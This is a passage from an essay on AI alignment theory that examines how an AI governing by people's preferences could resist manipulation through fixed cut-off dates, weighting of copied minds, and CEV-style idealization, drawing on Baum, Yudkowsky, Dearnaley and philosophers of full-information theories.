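Baum argues that an AI that follows society's values cannot learn from those values which kinds of influence are acceptable. Society's combined values depend partly on how people have influenced one another, and some of that influence, such as forced "re-education", is bad. An AI that accepted all of it could end up with badly biased values, so it needs a standard for telling good influence from bad. But the choice of standard affects what society's combined values turn out to be, so the AI needs the standard before it can know what those values are.

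Suppose 30 out of 100 people went to strict religious schools, and the AI asks everyone whether preferences that come from such schools should count. All 30 say yes. Of the other 70, 30 say yes and 40 say no. Yes wins 60 to 40 if the AI counts everybody, but no wins 40 to 30 if it leaves out the 30 whose preferences are in question. Each rule for whom to count wins a majority once the AI has adopted it, so the AI cannot use the vote to choose between them.

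The circularity does less harm when more people agree. If 90 of the 100, including most of the 30, thought that threats should never be rewarded, the AI would reach that answer whether or not it counted the former pupils. The designers would still have to choose which starting points to try, but the choice would matter less.

One reply to Baum is to ask each person how they wish to be influenced. Chloe might say she wants to hear both sides and doesn't want anyone to play on her fears. The AI would then judge changes in Chloe's preferences by her standard and changes in Ben's by his. This avoids the problem with the vote, because the 30 former pupils would judge only their own schooling. The approach could work reasonably well for adults who state their wishes before a campaign or film reaches them.

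It doesn't work for young children, who have no such views until someone teaches them. It can also fail for adults, as in a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that Colburn discusses. A woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. An AI that followed her views about her own desires would favor the obedience she was taught over her wish not to wash the dishes. The former pupils might approve of their schools for a similar reason. Factions could exploit this by first persuading people to welcome their influence. The designers would also still be imposing their own value, that each person should judge the influences on them, although many people would accept it.

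The other reply is to take the standard from outside society's current values. Existing law is one possible source, but laws also reflect past influence, and under an authoritarian government they may not come from people's values at all. Baum therefore thinks AI ethics should not rely only on combining people's values. In one design he suggests, the AI would mainly maximize the total quality of everyone's experience, and would follow people's combined values wherever that did not reduce the total much.

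An independent moral standard avoids the circularity, but one of the main reasons for having an AI govern by preferences was to keep programmers from imposing their own ethics. If they trust a moral theory enough to use it to decide whose preferences count, it is unclear why they shouldn't also use it to decide what to do with the land.

A standard for influence can cover much less than a complete morality. People who disagree about forests and shrines can still agree that nobody should win by threats or lies, and checking whether a campaign lied takes less wisdom than deciding how the land should be used. A large majority would probably support this minimal standard whichever preferences the AI began by counting.

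However, all five cases can occur without a threat or a lie, so the minimal standard would accept them all, including a tutor whose owners chose its topics to win supporters. The AI would need a further rule to catch that tutor, perhaps that anyone who teaches children must disclose how they choose what to teach. Religious and secular schools would probably disagree about how far such a rule should go.

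## Counting preferences as they stood on a fixed date

An AI ruler could avoid judging influence by choosing a cut-off date, recording what everyone wants on that day, and basing every later decision on the record. Censuses use a fixed date similarly. The National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2001) defines Census Day as the date for which people should describe their household, and since 1930 that date has been April 1 of years ending in zero. Parents who fill in the form on April 3 should leave out a baby born on April 2.

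Suppose the cut-off date is a Monday, and Dev takes Chloe walking in the forest on Tuesday. By evening, three of the five people prefer the forest to housing, but the AI builds the housing anyway because three of the five preferred housing on Monday. The walk no longer gains Dev 9 points, so he has no reason to take it unless he enjoys Chloe's company. Propaganda, new textbooks and large families also stop affecting the AI's decisions.

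If people have strict preferences, only a constant rule is conversion-proof, and this rule becomes constant once the date has passed. It is still better than always building housing, because people's preferences on Monday determined what the AI builds. If everyone had wanted the shrine that day, the AI would build the shrine.

The protection can fail in several ways. If the AI drops people from the record when they die, A's side can again win by killing B's supporters, so the record has to keep the dead. If a later majority has a one in ten chance of reopening the record, converting that majority is still worth a tenth of what it was. If the AI relies on interviews held after the date, Dev can still gain by changing what Chloe remembers. People can usually say accurately who lived in their household last Monday, but someone who has come to love the forest may sincerely believe she always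 did.

### Which date to choose

If the AI's designers announce a future cut-off date, everyone who wants to influence the AI will try to do so before then. In Corchón's model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize. If nobody discounts the future and one year's campaign has no effect on the next, the rivals spend as much on a single contest over a century of decisions as they would on a hundred yearly contests. The cut-off date then doesn't reduce total spending on persuasion, though it gives people a century without campaigns afterwards.

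Announcing the date also means that people are no longer protected when persuasion fades. Suppose A's side times a campaign so that its support rises from 48 to 55 percent on the day of the count. If support falls back to 49 percent by the following year, the AI will still favour A for the rest of the century, against the wishes of most people. Rivals would also have little time to correct a false claim made the day before the count.

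Keeping the date secret prevents a last-minute rush only among people who don't know the date, for whom it is much like a random one. The designers would know it, and a faction that bribed one of them could concentrate its whole campaign on the right week while its rivals spread theirs over years.

Suppose the AI draws lots every month, with a 1 in 100 chance of recording preferences that month and using them from then on. If control of the record is worth V, the rivals compete each month for a 1 percent chance of V, so each spends V/400. The draw takes 100 months on average, so each rival's expected spending is V/4, the same as before an announced date but spread over time.

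Drawing the date at random favors methods with lasting effects. A conversion that lasts one month has a 1 percent chance of being in effect when the AI makes its record, compared with 11 percent for one that lasts a year and 70 percent for one that lasts ten years. Factions would therefore put less into brief campaigns and more into lasting change, which probably means more attention to children. But if the AI counts only adults, a six-year-old would be counted only after turning 18, and the chance of that happening before the date drawn is 24 percent.

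The remaining option is a date that has already passed when people first hear of the rule. Only such a date prevents the race to convert people, because nobody can change past preferences. But it gives the designers more power, since they can find out how opinion stood on each date before choosing one. If A had 53 percent support in 2019, 49 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2025, designers who favoured B would find a reason to choose 2022. They could avoid suspicion of choosing a year to suit themselves by drawing it by lot in public.

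Backdating also works only if people don't expect it. If people today think there is a 5 percent chance that a future AI will use this year's preferences, then converting people this year is worth 5 percent of what it would be if that use were certain. The AI would also have to reconstruct what people wanted from surviving evidence, which gives factions a reason to forge or delete it. People who left few written records would be the hardest to represent accurately.

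### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

A faction can also prepare for a count by adding people to it. The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated this in 2010 with a story set in 2045. An institute is a week away from running CEV, which will give equal weight to every human being. Its rival, Dr. Evil, is too far behind to build an AI of his own, but he can scan a brain and run it as software. He decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies before the count.

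He has storage for only a few hundred uploads. But a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one, so he can store a trillion uploads if they are nearly identical. In case the AI treats identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. If the AI counts them all, eight billion other people will have less than 1 percent of the total weight.

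Dr. Evil has exploited an announced date without changing anybody's mind, and recording preferences on that date would make his advantage permanent. Some readers of the story hoped that the copies would quarrel because each would want to rule, but the copies would have no reason to if they all wanted the original to rule, or wanted the world run in a particular way.

Other readers suggested changing how the AI counts copies. It could treat very similar minds as one, but that would also penalize any community whose members think alike. It could instead weight people by their hours of unique experience. An adult of 34 has about 300,000 hours, so a trillion copies with one new hour each would add only as much weight as about 3.3 million such adults. To match eight billion of these adults, Dr. Evil would have to run every copy for 100 days, which he doesn't have the resources to do. Weighting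 by experience is a fairly good defence against copying, but it would give a six-year-old less than a fifth of the weight of a 34-year-old.

The AI could instead count the population as it was a week earlier, or as it was in 2000, before anyone could copy a mind. This looks simpler, but one reader objected that it only moves the problem back. Some groups grew faster than others between 1900 and 2000, and a cutoff of 2000 would let them keep the extra weight. A cutoff of 1900 would have the same problem, because some groups had also gained on others before then. The reader asked why Dr. Evil's gain was any less legitimate than those earlier ones.

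Conquest makes the objection more serious. As Baum points out, Indigenous peoples have less weight when only living people's preferences are counted, because of past genocide. Choosing a date before the European conquest of the Americas would undo that loss, but it would keep the results of earlier wars and count nobody who is alive today.

One reply is that the AI should discount only changes made to sway the count. Dr. Evil made his copies for that purpose, while most parents have children for other reasons. This matches the common intuition that he is cheating and they are not. It also stops the regress, since nobody in 1900 was trying to influence an AI.

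However, intention is a poor guide to whose weight is legitimate. Another reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of the count and copies himself a trillion times to test a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge the copies once one finds the answer. If the count happens while he is working, he outweighs everyone else as Dr. Evil would, but unintentionally. Conquerors who killed for land were not trying to affect an AI either, so the test would not discount their descendants' gains. It would also discount Ben's change of mind if his neighbour showed him the flood records to influence the AI.

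It is also unclear who should lose out. If a church urges its members to have more children to gain more say, and they do, discounting the children's preferences takes away the children's say because of what their parents intended. The same might be true of Dr. Evil's copies, if they are people.

The better defence of an early date is that it prevents people from manipulating the count, not that the population was fair on that date. If that is the rule's only purpose, the designers need go back no further than the last date before anyone had reason to try. By 2004, writers were discussing an AI that would follow people's wishes, but hardly anybody would have acted on the idea then, so a somewhat later date would probably do. This answers the regress objection about where to set the date, but it doesn't help peoples who had already lost most of their population. An AI ruler would need a separate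 way to compensate them.

### People who come later

A permanent record excludes more people every year. Suppose the AI counts everyone aged 18 or over on the cut-off date, people live to 80, and the population is stable. The record will leave out half of all adults after 31 years and all of them after 62.

Arbital's reasons for basing CEV on the people alive when it runs are that they form a simple group, that this group includes everyone in the current political process, and that the dead can't protest at being left out. It also says that young children should count despite being powerless, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. This reason also applies to people born after the cut-off date, who will live in that future for longer than anyone in the record and will be able to protest.

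Simplicity may not settle whose preferences to count. A reader commenting on the same page points out that some people will want equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and others will want weight for future generations. The reader doubts that any of these groups is such an obvious choice that nobody could argue for another.

The designers could let the people in the record decide whom to add. One reader of the Dr. Evil story proposed starting with people born before a set year, such as 2005, and asking them whether to include others. Later generations would then depend on the goodwill of earlier ones. Many people might well want their grandchildren to have a say, but if the AI follows that wish, the record no longer determines the outcome, and factions have a reason to convert the grandchildren.

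Yudkowsky's usual example of what can go wrong is an AI built by the ancient Greeks. On Arbital's page, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and every later generation would have had to live with that. Though the example caricatures the Greeks, he uses it to ask what they could have done, knowing they might be wrong, that would not have ruined the future by our standards. Recording their preferences on a particular day would not have helped. He thinks they would have had to specify which kinds of change count as improvement, such as changes that come from learning new facts, and this leads to idealization.

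A defender of the cut-off date could reply that the example judges the Greeks by modern values. Yudkowsky himself imagines them being horrified by a future without glorious deaths, so by their own standards a fixed record would have worked perfectly. The disagreement is about whether later generations tend to know better or merely want different things. Yudkowsky accepts that not every change is an improvement, and someone who expects values to get worse has a reason to freeze them now. But few people would be confident enough of their present values to impose them on everyone for a thousand years, and someone who has changed their mind about anything important should be less confident still. Yudkowsky (2004) joked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the text was current as of May and should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but the insight came after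 two days.

### Old answers to new questions

Even people who were right about everything on the cut-off date would have left many questions unanswered. Suppose that forty years after the AI recorded the five people's preferences, somebody proposes using the land for computers that run uploaded minds. The record shows how Ana ranked housing, the forest and the shrine, but she never considered this use. The AI could predict what she would have thought, but it would then be following its own prediction, with no answer from her to check it against.

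Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, considers a proposal to have an AI follow human values as they stood just before superintelligence, perhaps in the late 2020s. He worries that an AI could change the values it is supposed to follow, which he compares to steering by a compass in a vehicle with a strong magnetic field of its own. Values from before such an AI existed would be free of its influence. He grants that this date is more practical than a much earlier one, because the internet, videos and other records would contain a lot of evidence about what people wanted.

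Dearnaley objects that technology would soon raise questions that people in the 2020s had hardly thought about, such as how far to alter human genes, merge bodies with machines or copy minds. Their views would be naive because they had so little experience of these things. The problem would get worse over time, especially if the AI made technology advance quickly. Choosing an earlier date would not help. Dearnaley considers using the values of hunter-gatherers, whose way of life humans evolved for, but those values would offer even less guidance on such questions. Hunter-gatherer cultures also differed so much that the AI would still have to choose among them.

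The AI could instead follow a running average of people's preferences over a long period, so that the record never becomes very old. Dearnaley thinks this might be useful alongside another remedy, but that on its own it only delays the problem. Suppose the AI averages over 50 years, support for A has always been 48 percent, and A's side raises it to 55 percent and keeps it there. The average passes 50 percent after a little more than 14 years, and A wins.

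Averaging protects people from sudden swings. If all 100 people came to support A for one year and then changed back, the average would only reach about 49 percent. But under proportional division, averaging leaves the total reward for a conversion unchanged. Someone who converts to A for one year gains A's side one plot of land for that year without averaging, or a fiftieth of a plot in each of 50 years with it, which is the same total. Averaging weakens the incentive only for factions that care less about the distant future, and the factions that care most about it are probably the most willing to spend decades on children's upbringing.

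### The case for a fixed date

Despite these problems, a cut-off date has one large advantage over remedies that discount manipulated preferences, which is that the AI doesn't need a theory of manipulation. It can accept what Ema wanted on the Monday without deciding whether her parents indoctrinated her, and what the film's audience wanted without deciding whether their tears were appropriate. So nobody gains by persuading the AI that an opponent's preferences are not really the opponent's own.

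The rule is also unusually easy to check. If the designers publish the date and method, and store the record where nobody can alter it, outsiders can recalculate a decision and see whether the AI followed the rule. This would be much harder if the AI acted on what people would want after long reflection. A participant in the discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* makes a related argument for guiding an AI by the values people actually have. The participant sees no convincing evidence that a single set of improved values exists, or that it would be stable, good and shared by everyone. They concede that relying on present values has many downsides but ask what better option there is.

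This is a stronger argument for using people's actual preferences than for fixing them permanently, because people in fifty years will have actual preferences too. It applies best to a single decision that the AI will carry out soon. For the tract of land, designers could pick a random day from the previous year, use people's preferences on that day, and build whatever won. Hardly anyone would have been born or forgotten what they wanted since then, and few new uses for the land would have appeared. Factions would still campaign during any year they thought the designers might use, but they would have far less to gain from one tract of land than from permanent control of the AI.

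## Whether idealized preferences wash out propaganda

A record of what people wanted on a fixed date includes the effects of any earlier propaganda. An AI that followed idealized preferences would try to remove those effects by acting on what people would want if they were better informed and thought more carefully. If it did this well enough, a faction that had spent years spreading lies would gain nothing from them. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky meant partly to give people nothing to fight over.

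### How CEV would correct what people want

In the first of CEV's four main clauses, the AI asks what people would want if they "knew more". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that knew this would conclude that Fred wants box B.

The second clause, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. For example, someone may plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought they would find a much simpler way and prefer it.

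Under the third clause, people become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the stated reason. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred would want on reflection.

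Under the last clause, that people "had grown up farther together", the AI predicts how people would change by living and arguing with one another, since someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from anyone real. The AI could leave out social influences that people would rather not have, such as the most addictive trash television.

The AI then looks for wishes that these improved people share. It predicts all this from a detailed model of each person's mind, and leaves a question open where it can't predict the answer. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be cautious about wishes that people today couldn't understand. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

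### A deal between people who disagree

One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV is that people alive today should have no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. He tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same AI. He would refuse to make it follow the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions and have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and thought longer. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They should then follow the same advice themselves.

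The programmers expect everyone who reflects for long enough to see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky doesn't, but both sides can accept the procedure while its result is unknown. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that worked out the mass from evidence, especially before it announced an answer.

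A reader's comment on Arbital's page disputes that giving everyone equal weight would prevent conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and they may fight to keep it. The reader suggests that a rule meant to avoid conflict would give each person just enough influence that fighting would not be worthwhile. CEV therefore works best as a deal among people who already accept equal weight. Even they have something to fight over if they can change what the AI will find when it examines everybody's mind.

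### The wash-out argument

Nobody gains by converting Ben if the AI would reach the same conclusion about what he wants either way. The argument that idealization has this effect needs three premises:

- Propaganda works by giving people false beliefs or getting them to reason badly.
- Idealization corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning.
- Once the AI has corrected these, people who heard the propaganda want the same things as they would have wanted without it.

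Yudkowsky gives related reasons to expect people's idealized wishes to agree. Many disagreements come from different guesses about facts or from poor solutions to problems, and the first two clauses should reduce both. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out. The wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast conflicted because they hated each other, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. On this view, a faction that taught one group to hate another would be strengthening wishes that tend to cancel out.

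The argument is strongest on factual questions. An AI that responds to people's present preferences rewards invented reports of the spring floods as much as true ones. Idealization avoids this because the AI checks whether the land floods, and the idealized Ben knows the answer even if nobody ever told him. The AI would also tell him about the cheap drain that the forest campaign left out. Much of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from checkable claims, many of them inaccurate, so idealization might remove a large part of that persuasion's effect.

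If no conversion of any kind could change a person's idealized values, those values would be the same whatever the person wants now. The AI would then follow a constant rule, making decisions that don't depend on anyone's present preferences. When people have strict preferences, only a constant rule is conversion-proof. Some people would accept such a rule if it reflected what all humans would agree on after long thought. But designers who want people's actual differences to affect the AI's decisions have to leave persuaders some way to influence those decisions.

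### A false atrocity story

Suppose a pamphlet tells Ben that supporters of housing burned down a forester's home with his family inside. The story is false, but Ben believes it and switches to preferring the forest. This should be the easiest case for idealization. The AI works out what Ben would want if he knew the story was false, and concludes that he would prefer housing again.

His anger may outlast the belief, and the third clause can help with that. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks they do it out of the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Ben might change his mind too, provided he doesn't want to be a bitter person.

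A lie can also lead to real wrongs. Suppose some readers of the pamphlet attacked housing supporters, who struck back and killed Ben's brother. Although the crime in the pamphlet was invented, the killing was real, so knowing more will not remove Ben's reason for hating the killers. He would learn that a lie had started the violence, and might blame the pamphlet's authors as well, but each side would now have true grievances against the other. Idealization would therefore work better on false stories that nobody has yet acted on than on those that have already started a conflict.

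### A loyalty learned in childhood

Ema wants the shrine because her parents raised her to love it. Suppose she believes nothing false about it and has made no error in reasoning. Then the first premise of the wash-out argument fails, because her upbringing made her loyal to the shrine without any lie or fallacy.

Philosophers have long tested idealization on such cases. According to full-information theories, a person's good is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, in a post comparing these theories with CEV. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. This wording allows for the different needs of the informed and the uninformed. Someone who knows every film's starting time has no desire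 to look one up, but would want their uninformed self to do so.

Richard Brandt came closest to describing an actual procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that people undergoing it repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without any other influence such as a therapist's prestige, praise and blame, rewards, or induced relaxation. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and as rational otherwise.

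Brandt conceded that some desires might resist the treatment because people had learned them so firmly as children, and that his definition made these desires rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. It means that if no amount of information would weaken an alcoholic's desire to drink, the desire is rational even when he has lost his family, job and friends. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the treatment would actually diminish it. By that standard, the more deeply a faction instils a loyalty in children, the more likely the loyalty is to count as rational.

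Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for desires that facts do not affect. An AI could decline to count these, which would exclude Ema's loyalty to the shrine. But it would probably also exclude most people's love for their children and their homes, which facts did not create and would not destroy.

Some evidence suggests that early teaching can survive a great deal of correction. Voigtländer and Voth found that Germans who were children under the Nazis were still more anti-Semitic than other Germans after fifty years of official rejection of anti-Semitism. Official rejection is a much weaker treatment than the vivid and repeated information Brandt proposed. His treatment might have removed the prejudice, but he did not claim that it always would.

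It is also unclear why idealization would remove such loyalties. The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should idealize them. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch itself determined the time, new batteries would not make it more accurate. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that idealization gives people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing between, much as ice cream tasters clean their palates between flavours. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it does not help against the influence of Ema's parents. Ema can understand exactly what life with the shrine, the forest or the housing would be like and still want the shrine.

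### Values that choose their own corrections

A faction could do even better by teaching people what counts as an improvement. Suppose a school teaches children that doubt is a weakness and that the best people are the most devoted. When the AI later asks the former pupils what kind of people they wish they were, they say "more devoted". The third clause of CEV would then strengthen what the school taught them.

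Yudkowsky also wanted people to decide which of their own desires the AI should take into account. Before working out what Fred would want, the AI asks whether he wants a given desire included. This lets Fred exclude a hatred he is ashamed of, but it would also let the former pupils exclude their curiosity about other ways of life.

Many people might set limits of this kind. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will come to agree about values, predicts that some will accept only reflection that cannot make them give up a starting belief, such as environmentalism, a religion or the overriding importance of their own group. It compares them to politicians, who choose advisers to help them carry out their worldview and rarely to tell them it is wrong.

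Yudkowsky's partial answer is to correct facts and reasoning first. The AI would first work out what the former pupils would count as wisdom if they knew more and had thought longer, and then what they would want if they were wiser by that standard. If the school had told them that doubters go mad, they would learn that this is false and might then want to doubt a little. But if they value devotion for its own sake, no fact may change their minds. The AI could expose them to every argument anyway, but then its designers would be deciding what counts as an improvement.

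They would have to decide some of this anyway. Arbital notes that a superintelligence could find spinning pixel patterns that change people's minds by effectively hacking their brains, so it needs to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change minds. Arbital would draw the distinction using conditions that people themselves endorse, but the school has taught its pupils which conditions to choose.

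Arbital also considers a pill that makes people think murder is right. Taking it would not make murder right, because in Arbital's theory what is right for people depends on the minds they have before they take it. A participant in the discussion *ideal advisor theories and personal cev* makes a similar point about heroin. As an addict he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he wants an AI to judge possible futures by his present values, not to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. Both answers protect people from changes that have not happened yet. But if a faction hands out the pill before the AI examines anyone, the AI starts from the values the pill produced.

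### When the order of arguments matters

Propaganda could also survive idealization by reaching people first. Suppose Chloe hears an argument that old forests have value apart from their use to people. It convinces her, and a later argument about the needs of homeless families moves her only slightly. If she had heard the argument about families first, she would have committed to housing and found the one about forests sentimental. She need not believe anything false or make a mistake in either case. With ten such arguments, the AI would have more than 3.6 million orders to choose from.

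More reflection may not bring her two possible selves together. A Forethought essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close after ten metres, but after a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Facts and logic also leave many choices open, such as how to resolve contradictions between one's values, how much to trust intuition over a simple theory, and how far to move from one's starting point. The essay accepts that a lot of present disagreement is factual and that AI could help settle it. It also says people would be more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, though they might not want to act on them. An implanted difference could therefore shrink at first, as people corrected their factual mistakes, and then grow.

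Sobel's ice cream tasters deal with the problem by changing the order of the flavours, which is harder to do with whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88 summarizes the argument, some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one can bias a person's experience of the next. The AI could imagine someone who lives many lives in turn, forgets each before beginning the next, and remembers them all at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and so many memories might drive the person mad.

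Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity would already need to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either one. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He suggests that the problem might go away if "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing. But an upbringing can limit what people are capable of appreciating, so this definition would help some of the upbringing's effects survive idealization.

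The most practical remedy is a parliament of possible selves, which crazy88 and the co-author adapt from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Chloe, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. None of them would need to live several lives or lose their memory. A campaign that reached the real Chloe before the simulation might raise the share of versions favouring the forest from 55 to 57 percent. If the AI divided her weight in proportion to the vote, the campaign would gain two percentage points of it. Under majority voting, the campaign would gain nothing, because the forest was already ahead, but a rise from 49 to 51 percent would give the forest all of her weight. Dividing her weight proportionally would therefore be safer than letting the largest group decide for her.

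### Taking an influence out of someone's life

Some versions of Chloe in that parliament would date from before the campaign. The AI could go further and predict what each person would want if a particular influence had never reached them. This might work well for Ben, because he was an adult with settled views when he read the pamphlet, and the AI can imagine the same Ben on the same day without it.

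The AI could remove the influence of Ema's upbringing only by imagining a different one. She might want the forest if foresters had raised her, or housing if a builder had. Dearnaley argues that no upbringing is neutral, so removing outside influence would not reveal a single set of true human values. Even the hunter-gatherer upbringing that humans evolved for took many forms.

Dearnaley thinks an AI could recognize the crudest methods of indoctrination because they do visible damage. These include teaching people that they must not think rationally about certain subjects, terrifying them with eternal torture, and burdening them with crippling guilt. An AI could try to correct for that damage without knowing what a neutral childhood would be, and this would deal with some of the worst indoctrination. But a patient tutor who answered every question honestly and often brought up woodland would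 do no such damage, so the influence of the woodland lessons would remain.

Averaging over many upbringings does not wash out propaganda, though it looks fairer than choosing one upbringing. Suppose the AI predicts what Ema would want after growing up in every kind of home in her society, and takes the average. If one home in ten teaches love of the shrine, and the teaching always works, then a tenth of the weight given to Ema's preferences goes to the shrine, as does a tenth of everyone else's. The total is the same as if the AI had counted people's actual preferences. A faction that extended its teaching from 10 to 15 percent of homes would gain exactly as much as it would without the averaging. To avoid this, the designers would have to decide how much weight each kind of home deserves regardless of how common it is, which amounts to choosing an ideal upbringing.

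Removing an old influence also changes much else. If the AI imagines that a newspaper that closed a century ago had never existed, some couples will never have met and many people now alive will not exist. Dearnaley compares predicting how values develop to forecasting the weather, where small errors grow until the forecast is useless. The method is therefore most reliable for recent influences on adults, but the effects of those influences tend to fade anyway.

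### When one percent survives

Suppose idealization removes 99 percent of an implanted difference. If converting Chloe would have gained Dev 9 points, it now gains him 0.09. But an AI ruler may also raise the stakes. If its decisions are worth a thousand times as much as an ordinary political victory, and converting someone takes no more resources than before, then converting Chloe gains Dev 90 points, ten times the original 9. To keep the gain from rising, idealization would have to remove at least 99.9 percent of the difference.

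Corchón's model of rival campaigns gives the same tenfold ratio. If the prize rises from V to 1,000V but persuasion can affect only 1 percent of the larger prize, two equal rivals compete for 10V, and each spends 2.5V instead of 0.25V.

These figures are for an AI that rewards even a small change in what people want, as it does under proportional division. Majority rule offers more protection, at least when everyone can predict the idealized vote. Suppose A's side would get 49.9 percent after idealization. It needs more than another tenth of a percentage point to win, so if only one convert in a hundred stays converted, it would have to convert more than 10 percent of the population. If it were five points behind, converting everyone on the other side would not be enough.

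But no faction will know in advance what billions of people would want after long reflection. Suppose A's side thinks its idealized support is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Converting 10 percent of the population would add a tenth of a point to that support, which raises the side's chance of winning by half a percentage point. If winning is worth 1,000V, that increase is worth 5V. Uncertainty about the margin therefore removes much of the protection that majority rule would otherwise give.

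The effect of the surviving 1 percent also depends on how it is distributed among the converts. A's side gains votes if one convert in a hundred keeps the new preference completely. If every convert instead keeps a hundredth of the change, only people who were nearly indifferent would change their votes. An AI that added up the intensity of people's preferences would treat the two cases alike.

A faction's effort on propaganda depends on how much of the effect it expects to survive idealization, not on how much actually does. If none survives but the faction believes that 5 percent will, it will still run the campaign, and people will have to live with the hatred it stirs up until the AI takes over. False confidence can also discourage propaganda. The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment expected reflection to convert the whole world to Islam, so they had no reason to convert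 people themselves. If every faction were that sure of being right, CEV could prevent the race to convert people even if it did not wash out propaganda.

Factions that are less sure will look for methods that last. Suppose idealization preserves 0.1 percent of beliefs in false stories and 20 percent of loyalties taught in school, and that both methods convert equally many people for the same effort. If a faction puts nine tenths of its effort into false stories and the rest into schooling, about 2 percent of its influence will survive. If it puts everything into schooling, 20 percent will. Tests on today's propaganda would therefore make idealization look more effective than it would be once factions had adapted to it. Schooling takes many years, though, so factions could not adapt much if the AI were only a year or two away.

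CEV's requirement of agreement also creates an opportunity for factions that want the AI to do nothing. In Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, and he meant agreement to be easier to block than to create. A faction that liked things as they were could therefore try to give a minority a strong objection that would survive reflection, without convincing most people. Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's starting design, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

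### Fighting over the definition and the Last Judge

Even if idealization removed the effects of propaganda, factions could still try to influence how the designers define idealization. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different results, each of which would look best by its own standard. He hopes that the AI will use its first definition only to work out a better one, correcting small initial errors along the way. But if this process could settle on any of several definitions, the starting one may decide which the AI reaches.

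Factions have an obvious reason to fight over the length of reflection. A faction whose followers would lose their faith after a thousand years of thought will want the AI to stop after ten, and it can support this with respectable philosophy. Rosati's other objection to full-information theories is that people may not care what their ideal adviser cares about. A person without empathy might be unmoved by an adviser who had it, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly argues that our hypothetical selves cannot settle what we should value unless we choose to let them. Because these are real reasons for caution about long reflection, it is hard to tell an honest objector from a faction protecting its creed.

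Yudkowsky's main protection is that nobody can easily predict which definition helps whom. The choices would be about mathematics and training, with no mention of Democrats or Republicans. He jokes that the random numbers used to start the program might determine who rules Australia, and sees no point in fighting over them. This protection works only as long as nobody can predict the results. A faction with its own capable AI might be able to estimate the results of several definitions and lobby for the one it liked.

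A mistake in the definition could be disastrous, so someone may still have to look at the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see what the AI was going to do and answer only yes or no. In the version on Arbital's page, the Judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the answer.

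A good future might look terrible to the Judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. A Judge from 1800 could have vetoed that future for the wrong reason. But without a Judge, nobody would catch an obvious error before it became permanent. Arbital describes this as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, because anyone who sees the result will be tempted to replace it with something they like better.

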